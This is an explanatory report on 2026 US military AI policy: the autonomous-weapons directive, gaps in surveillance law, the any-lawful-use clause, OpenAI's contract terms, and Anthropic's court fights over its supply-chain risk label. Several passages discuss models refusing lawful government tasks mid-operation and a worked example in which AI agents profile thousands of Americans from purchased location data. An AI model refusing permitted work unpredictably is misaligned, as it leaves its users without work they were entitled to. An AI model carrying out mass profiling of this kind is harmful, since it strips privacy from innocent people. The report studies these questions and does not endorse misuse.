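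All weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and in 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. An operator need not approve every shot. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so their judgment may consist of deciding when and where to switch on the automatic defenses. If a strike on a building is planned days ahead, the directive would presumably require someone to examine the target.

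A flexible standard makes sense for such different weapons. But the Department decides what is appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed measure for showing that it decided wrongly.

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the formation counts as a "specific target group". By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets, or whether the commander would be responsible if a drone hit something else. Hegseth's Swarm Forge project, which asks companies for swarms that do not follow a fixed script, could raise these questions in practice.

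The directive may also not cover language models that suggest targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them may soon make the important decision. CSIS wants the definition to include such software. Under the narrower reading, Agent Network could suggest which launchers to strike without the directive applying, provided an officer gave the order. The directive also contains no specific testing procedures for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

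These limits may not last, because the Department can replace the current directive, which Kathleen Hicks approved as Deputy Secretary, without a vote in Congress. In his memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

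An update could also make the rules stricter, for example by adopting CSIS's definition. No new version appears to be public.

### How far does the law limit surveillance of Americans?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a judge's warrant to read someone's messages. For intelligence work inside the country, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires an order from a special court before an agency can target an American. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement.

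Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes two large gaps in this protection. The anonymous writers are not lawyers, but they consulted a national security law expert for parts of the analysis.

The first gap is incidental collection. Intelligence agencies are allowed to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. If they tap an undersea cable to do so, they may also pick up messages from millions of Americans, because it is often hard to tell whose traffic is in a cable before capturing it. They can keep these messages and later search them for a particular person. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials use "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching everyone's data at once, not for gathering it. An official and a company could therefore both promise to avoid mass surveillance and mean different things.

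The second gap is data that the government buys. Phone apps and advertisers collect data on people's locations and habits, which companies called data brokers sell. Astral Codex Ten goes a little too far in saying that the government can do whatever it wants with most of this data, because the Department's intelligence agencies have internal rules, some of which require a foreign-intelligence purpose. But those rules are largely executive orders and Department directives, which an administration can rewrite.

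Location data is partly an exception. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from their phone company. But in that case the government had compelled a company to hand over the records, so government lawyers can argue that the ruling does not cover purchases.

### An example with purchased location data

Suppose a Department office wants to find people who may be passing secrets to a foreign government. It buys a year of location records for ten million phones in the United States. The records contain no names. An analyst asks which phones spent time both at a factory that makes missile parts and near that government's consulate.

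Ordinary database software can do this search, which finds 3,000 phones. The frontier model then works out where each phone is at night, matches the address to property records, reads the likely owner's public posts, and writes a profile with a suspicion score. An analyst who spent two hours on each phone would need about three years, while a group of AI agents might finish in an afternoon. Most of the 3,000 people probably went to the consulate for a visa or work nearby.

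Whether the office may do this depends on which rules apply:

- Under the law, the office would have a reasonable argument. It has a foreign-intelligence purpose and bought the data instead of demanding it. A court might disagree, but the people concerned would probably never learn of the search and so could not sue.
- Under the any-lawful-use clause alone, the supplier could object only if the search was illegal, and the Department's lawyers would make the first decision about that.
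- Under a contract that banned mass domestic surveillance and let the supplier enforce the ban, the supplier could refuse to take part.

No agency used to have enough staff to examine everyone in a large database, and that limit protected people here more than the law did. AI removes much of that protection without any change in the law.

### Who should set the limits?

Emil Michael's main argument for the clause is that one private company should not control the American military's rules and policies, as quoted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a Secretary, but neither chooses a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, the same mission might also be allowed with one model and forbidden with another. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept it was worrying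 that private corporations can make decisions in war that are a state's responsibility.

This argument is strong against a company directing operations but weaker against a company declining to sell something. A supplier that refuses to help with surveillance does not stop the Department from buying another model. The Department had more reason to worry about a refusal when Claude was the only frontier model on its most highly classified networks, but it now has several suppliers.

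The other argument is that a model might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. A ship's crew could ask it to rank incoming drones by threat, for example, and it could decline because the request involves killing. A company could also withdraw its service during a war. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. The danger is real, but a narrower contract could deal with most of it. Commanders most need to know the limits in advance, so the Department could require a list of permitted uses and six months' notice before any withdrawal, then test for refusals before troops depended on the model.

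Opponents of the clause point to gaps in the law. Congress passed FISA decades before an AI system could read millions of messages, and has not settled how much human control a weapon needs. They argue that if companies drop their own limits on use before lawmakers fill these gaps, the Department will have more freedom than anyone chose to give it.

The government that uses the model also judges which uses are lawful. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that he could authorize the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Astral Codex Ten recounts that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program and that Congress eventually ended it. If a supplier bound by an any-lawful-use clause had objected at the time, the government would have insisted that the program was legal.

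Going to court would not have brought quick relief. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards, which can take months or years. "Other transaction" agreements do not guarantee even that process.

Companies also know things about their models that a customer may not, such as which tasks the models tend to get wrong. A supplier whose model confuses trucks with tanks might forbid its use in targeting for safety reasons, rather than to influence foreign policy. But it could warn the Department about the problem without having a veto. In their 2025 contracts, the four suppliers agreed to hold exercises with the Department to forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf doubts this is enough, because she thinks the companies' forecasts have contained little evidence and tend to serve their own interests.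 Independent tests would be more convincing than a warning or a veto from the supplier.

ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes Castro's argument that Congress should set the limits by law and the Pentagon should explain its approach to human control and auditing. This is better than leaving the matter to either side, and it would meet Michael's objection because elected officials would make the rules. Until Congress acts, though, removing the companies' limits leaves both disputed areas largely to rules that the executive branch controls.

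### What did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, after a few days of talks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". The company published parts of it on 28 February and added stricter terms on surveillance on 2 March, after public criticism. As a starting point, the agreement lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The table lists the safeguards in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and the main doubt about each.

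| Subject | Safeguard | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not direct them independently where law or Department policy requires human control | The Department writes the policy |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not make decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | The Department writes some of those rules too |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Intentionally" may not cover Americans who turn up in a search for foreign spies |
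| Intelligence agencies | The National Security Agency and similar Department agencies cannot use the service without a new agreement | The two sides could sign one |
| Location of the model | It runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment at the front | A model in a data center could steer a drone remotely |
| Safety filters | OpenAI runs them and decides how they work | It is unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use |
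| OpenAI's staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part | Altman told employees that they do not make operational decisions |

The surveillance terms improved most. The first version referred to existing law, which left the Department largely free to use purchased data. The amended version bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and explicitly includes commercially acquired data. In the example above, it would clearly stop an office from compiling profiles of Americans if they were the intended targets. The Department could still argue that it was looking for foreign agents and collected the Americans' data incidentally. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could make the ban ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets a procedure for such cases.

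The terms on weapons are weaker. OpenAI also promises that its technology will not direct any autonomous weapons, but the published contract language forbids this only where another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require human control for every weapon. The company relies partly on keeping its models in the cloud, but that is an obstacle only when the radio link fails, for example because an enemy jams it.

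OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The published wording gives OpenAI some support on testing, where it cites the directive of 25 January 2023 by date. The passage on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date, so a new directive could probably loosen that requirement.

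The filters may be the most important safeguard, because they can stop misuse before it happens, while a lawyer can only object afterward. They also conflict most directly with Hegseth's wish for models without such constraints. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

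The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents. In the version of 27 February, the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI would check that the Department keeps to the terms. OpenAI's engineers can work alongside combatant commands, but that does not show that they can stop anything.

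An earlier document described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI told The Intercept that the Department had proposed the phrase and the company had rejected it. The Department said that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase. They may well be right. The 27 February version has the same heading, but the text beneath it is blacked out. Even if the phrase was only a proposal, it supports Tillipman's view that the Department wants fewer technical refusals as well as fewer contract limits.

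### What is known about Google and the other suppliers?

Much less is public about the other companies' terms. Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for those documents in September. The papers it had received from the two companies' earlier deals contained no oversight section. Toh and Mullins write that the new deals with Anthropic's competitors appear to give the Department more control over how it uses the models. OpenAI asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company, but no public evidence shows that Google or xAI accepted them.

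Sources also disagree about how many companies the Department cleared for classified networks in May. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* also lists seven, but with SpaceX in place of xAI, a minor difference because Elon Musk runs both. Kane and Chaudhry count eight suppliers, possibly because one company joined after the first announcement.

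A usage policy would matter little if the supplier delivers an open-weight model. The Department can run such a model on its own computers, where the supplier has no filters and cannot switch the model off.

### Did the Department meet the July deadline?

Every contract for AI services was due to include standard any-lawful-use language by 8 July 2026. No such clause appears to be public, nor does any statement on whether the Department met the deadline.

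Through its agreement with OpenAI, the Department secured its main demand from one important supplier more than four months before the deadline. But the two sides negotiated those terms, whereas Hegseth had asked for standard wording across the Department, which would also cover a small company that sells a chatbot to an Army depot. Harper mentions no such wording in describing the October templates on unbiased AI, but the Department may still have met the deadline by sending its contracting officers a separate instruction.

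The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, publicly proposed a clause for civilian agencies that would require AI systems to be available for "any lawful" government purpose. Tillipman reported in March that the draft also barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft was more explicit than Hegseth's order because it addressed refusals directly.

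The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes its main purpose as protecting government data. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. Suppliers must report a serious violation within 72 hours and pass most of the requirements on to certain subcontractors. The clause also takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, so it could override part of a usage policy even without the draft's ban on refusals, but only on subjects the clause covers.

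GSA published drafts and extended the comment period, so companies and civil-liberties groups could object to specific wording before the clause took effect. A formal rulemaking is still to come. The military version could matter more because it covers weapons and intelligence, but Hegseth ordered it in part of one sentence, and the public has had no draft to comment on.

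## Why was Anthropic excluded, and what have the courts decided?

The Department excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept the any-lawful-use clause. Besides ending a contract, Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts, winning in California in August 2026 and losing in Washington in September.

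### A trusted supplier with two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic one of its four contracts worth up to $200 million, to run for two years.

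Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

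The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when the Department and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two bans. In January, Hegseth ordered the clause for all AI contracts, extending his staff's earlier demand to every supplier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael argued about the bans by email from December to early March. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people. He offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

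Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but the Department disliked the idea, presumably because a commander under missile attack would have no time to make the call.

In February Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the American intervention in Venezuela. The Department complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, probably the same one. It is unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself. Before Hegseth acted against the company, Amodei assured the Department that Anthropic did not object to this use.

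### The deadline and the refusal

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the Department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

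If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to force the company to supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Hegseth also gave Anthropic a much tighter deadline than he had given his own officials, who had until 8 July.

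Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

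Other agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Department wrote its formal justification afterwards. Michael explained the risk in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 6 March the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin dates the order to 5 March.

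### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two laws at once, and each designation led to its own court case.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed after concerns about attacks on military networks in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Type of risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may sabotage, take data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
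| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's post. The second case went straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, because the 2018 law lets an excluded supplier petition that court within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

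On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all the measures challenged in Anthropic's California case. The order did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department could therefore keep removing Claude under the 2018 law, regardless of the California case.

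### Why did Anthropic win in California?

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had broken the law that the first designation relied on.

In a retaliation case, a company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action without that speech. Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

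The Department replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin did not accept this. The two bans had been in place for two years, during which the Department had cleared Anthropic for classified work. The government's records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute.

Lin also relied on the fact that Trump and Hegseth acted a day after Amodei publicly refused. This timing is weaker evidence, because Hegseth's deadline expired the day they acted and he had threatened the designation before Amodei's refusal. Michael's complaints about the press are harder to dismiss, because they appear in the document that was supposed to describe a security risk.

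That document also contained a technical mistake. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic's experts explained that a model does not change once the military has installed it, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The Department must test and approve any new version before it can replace the installed one. The government did not dispute any of this.

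In court the government resorted to arguing that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. Such flaws can be hard to find, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. That left its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic, which Lin thought officials had themselves undermined. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had reportedly begun using it.

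The procedure was also faulty. Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this in his letter, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Department had considered. The government also acted without giving Anthropic a chance to answer the accusations. Given one, the company could have corrected the mistake about remote control in a short letter.

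The government had already retreated from the ban on "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Department separately told them not to.

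Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes. But Anthropic won a permanent injunction and the cancellation of the designation, according to *supply chain risk*, a series of posts by Gellis and Masnick on the blog Techdirt.

### Why did it lose in Washington?

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The law professor Eugene Volokh published long extracts from it in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

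The case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if there is a significant risk that it will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or control its use. Katsas and Rao accepted the Department's broad definition, under which manipulating something means operating or controlling it, whatever the motive.

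On that definition, the majority thought the Department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument over a military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

On the constitutional claims, the judges found that Anthropic had received prompt notice, with reasons, and then a fair chance to contest the exclusion. They also found no retaliation, because the Department had acted over the company's refusal to accept a contract term the Department considered essential, not over its support for AI regulation.

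Katsas acknowledged that a restricted model might shut down during an operation and that an unrestricted one might invent a target. He concluded that the president and the Secretary must decide how to balance these risks.

The facts in the majority opinion apply less well to Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, than the opinion suggests. Lin described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov has no filter that can block a request, but its training could still lead it to refuse one, and no officer can predict exactly when. Katsas therefore has a point about reliability, although it also applies to other companies' models.

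Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she accepted that "manipulate" can mean what the majority said, as in manipulating a doorknob by turning it. But she thought the surrounding text favored Anthropic's narrower reading, which covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The acts listed just before the word support her reading, since sabotage and introducing malicious functions are things an enemy would do.

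Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Henderson also relied on the law's history, which concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

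The two readings would affect other suppliers very differently. Suppose a company sells the Army navigation software that stops working above a certain speed, and the manual mentions this limit. Under the majority's definition, the Secretary could exclude the company if he considered the risk significant, because the company controls how the product works. Henderson's definition would not allow this because nobody was deceived, so the Secretary would have to buy different software or negotiate.

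This is probably why other technology companies are worried. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

### How can both rulings stand?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit judged different orders under different laws. To uphold the first designation, Lin would have had to find that Anthropic was an "adversary" likely to "subvert" a system. Katsas and Rao had to find only a significant risk that Anthropic would "manipulate" a system, which in their view requires no hostility. Lin's court is also in a different circuit, so it does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decisions.

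Three examples show what the combination means in practice:

- Palantir cannot put Claude into Maven, because the surviving designation keeps it out of the Department's systems.
- The boot maker can use Claude for its customers' emails, because Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.
- The Treasury can buy Claude again if it wants to, because she also blocked Trump's order.

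Anthropic therefore kept most of its other business. It had told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of dealing with it.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions. They differ partly because Lin reviewed two angry public posts and a ban that reached far beyond the military, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about the Department's own supply chain. But both designations arose from the same dispute, and both relied heavily on Michael's memorandum. Lin concluded that Hegseth acted mainly because Anthropic criticized the government, while Katsas concluded that he acted because the company refused a contract term.

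On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

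No decision on the petition for rehearing appears to be public. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

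### Who has the better case?

The Department's best argument is that a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on a model whose supplier might object partway through. Canceling Anthropic's contract would not have solved this, because Maven had received Claude through Palantir. The Department also needed a way to remove Claude from other companies' products.

Anthropic can answer that the Department could already have written its contracts to require Palantir and others to use a different model, and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the change. By this argument, the designation added only a punishment and a warning to other companies not to criticize the government in public.

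Anthropic's answer is very strong against Trump's order and Hegseth's post, because a Treasury clerk who summarizes a report with Claude doesn't affect military operations, and neither does a boot maker that uses it. The exclusion from military systems is a closer question. The Department could lawfully have achieved much the same result through its contracts, so the dispute is mainly about whether Congress allowed the Secretary to do it by calling Anthropic a security risk.

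In June Trump tried a narrower remedy. His memorandum on military AI required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, Constantin reports. The rule applies equally to all suppliers and directly addresses Michael's original fear, but it would not help if a model's existing training led it to refuse an order.

### How hard was it to replace Claude?

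Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for the change, so they evidently did not think the military could switch at once. The war with Iran began the day after their posts, with Claude still in use in Maven. In its emergency motion, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

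Engineers write a system's instructions and software around the way one model responds, so replacing the model can break the system. For example, a program might read a list of coordinates that Claude has extracted from intelligence reports. If the new model puts latitude and longitude in a different order, the program may fail or mark the wrong place on a map. Engineers must find and fix such differences, and then testers and security officials have to review the system again.

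Several trade associations told Lin's court that the contractors they represented faced "a compliance crisis", because their products already included work done with Anthropic's help and the rules for such cases were unclear. A company might know which of its programs use Claude, for instance, but not which lines of code an engineer wrote with it two years earlier. Some companies would have to redesign products they sold to the government.

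The 180 days ran out in early September. That month Michael said the Department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. In the autumn the Department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. It seems to have finished a few weeks late, a short delay for a change of this size during a war.

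Hegseth ordered open architectures and set a 30-day target for new models, but removing one company's models took the Department more than six months, even with an order from the president. The Department does not appear to have published what the change cost or whether the replacements work as well as Claude did.

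## Who can check or change the strategy?

By law, the Secretary of Defense has authority over the whole Department, so Hegseth's strategy binds every officer and civilian under him. The president can overrule it, and Congress can override it by statute. Courts can also strike down decisions that break the law, as a federal judge did with one of Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic.

The Department of the Air Force acknowledges this hierarchy in its own AI strategy, which lists laws its staff must still obey, including the Privacy Act. If an Air Force office wanted an AI agent to keep searchable files on individual employees, the Privacy Act would generally require a public notice first. Neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive that requirement, though they could waive an extra form required only by the Air Force.

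Because the strategy is a memorandum, it is also easy to replace. Hegseth issued it without a vote or public comment period, and the next Secretary can withdraw it the same way. The 2020 ethical principles are just as easy to replace, because Mark Esper also adopted them by memorandum. Some effects of the strategy would outlast it. For instance, a contract that permits all lawful uses stays in force until it ends or the parties renegotiate it.

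### The President's June memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies and other national security offices as well as the Department. Trump orders Hegseth to bring all relevant Department policies into line with it and to review them every year. He groups his own policy under four pillars:

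- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models.
- Adaptation: agencies adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- Assurance: agencies make sure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously.
- Accountability: agencies do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain answerable for this.

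Hegseth had already ordered most of what is in the first two pillars. The table compares the two documents on the subjects where their differences matter most.

| Subject | Hegseth's strategy (January) | Trump's memorandum (June) | Effect on the January orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Within 30 days of public release | "Without delay" | Repeated, less precisely |
| Suppliers' limits | Any-lawful-use clause in contracts | No supplier may be able to disable or change a system without approval; contracts with repeat offenders end | Strengthened |
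| Reliability | Slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" | All AI must be steerable and controllable; agencies develop standard tests | Limited |
| Autonomous weapons | No new rule | Hegseth must update Directive 3000.09 and review it yearly | Unknown until the update is public |
| Surveillance | Any lawful use | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Mostly repeated |
| Computing power | "Substantial resources", with no amount or date | A joint plan within 90 days | Strengthened |

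The memorandum's strictest rules apply to suppliers. Agency heads must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the four pillars. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring singled out this order for its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

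The order still seems to allow safeguards that a supplier has negotiated. OpenAI, for example, runs its own filters on its models, and the Department agreed to them in the contract. A company that secretly added a filter later would be in a much weaker position.

Trump asks for more on reliability than Hegseth did. He defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. If an official cites Hegseth's line about "imperfect alignment" to skip a safety test, a colleague can now answer that the president requires the system to be steerable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from careful governance to speed. That is fair when comparing it with the 2024 Biden memorandum it replaced,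 but it is more cautious than Hegseth's strategy.

It offers less to people worried about surveillance, because a ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing to the law and the government can itself authorize many searches of purchased data. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the passages on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service".

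### Is there a one-month limit, and who is in charge of assurance?

Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing procedures and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. He did not say how small the gap must become. The public text does not require agencies to deploy new models within a month, although Kane and Chaudhry write that Trump mandated deployment in "just a month". The 30-day target therefore seems to come only from Hegseth's order, and the next Secretary could relax it without contradicting the president. The classified annex that Trump ordered might contain a firmer deadline.

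Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The first objection is at least partly wrong, because Trump told the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the National Security Agency and Hegseth to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices, and to propose standard methods for testing AI. Both were due by 3 October.

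No single person answers for the result. Hegseth gave each pace-setting project one accountable leader because he thinks shared responsibility slows work down, and the same reasoning should apply to testing. Outsiders may also never see the methods, because Trump's advisers review them first and the agencies will publish them only "where appropriate".

Trump tells agencies to give priority to research on reliable and controllable AI, and he wants a test range for national security uses, but Kane and Chaudhry rightly point out that he sets aside no funds for either. A president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, but he could have asked Congress for a specific amount.

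Another of Trump's orders could limit the strategy more than the assurance pillar does. He gave the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules, 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems. He wants it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. If the new policy required the same for targeting software, the Department could not put a new model into that software on day 30 and correct it later.

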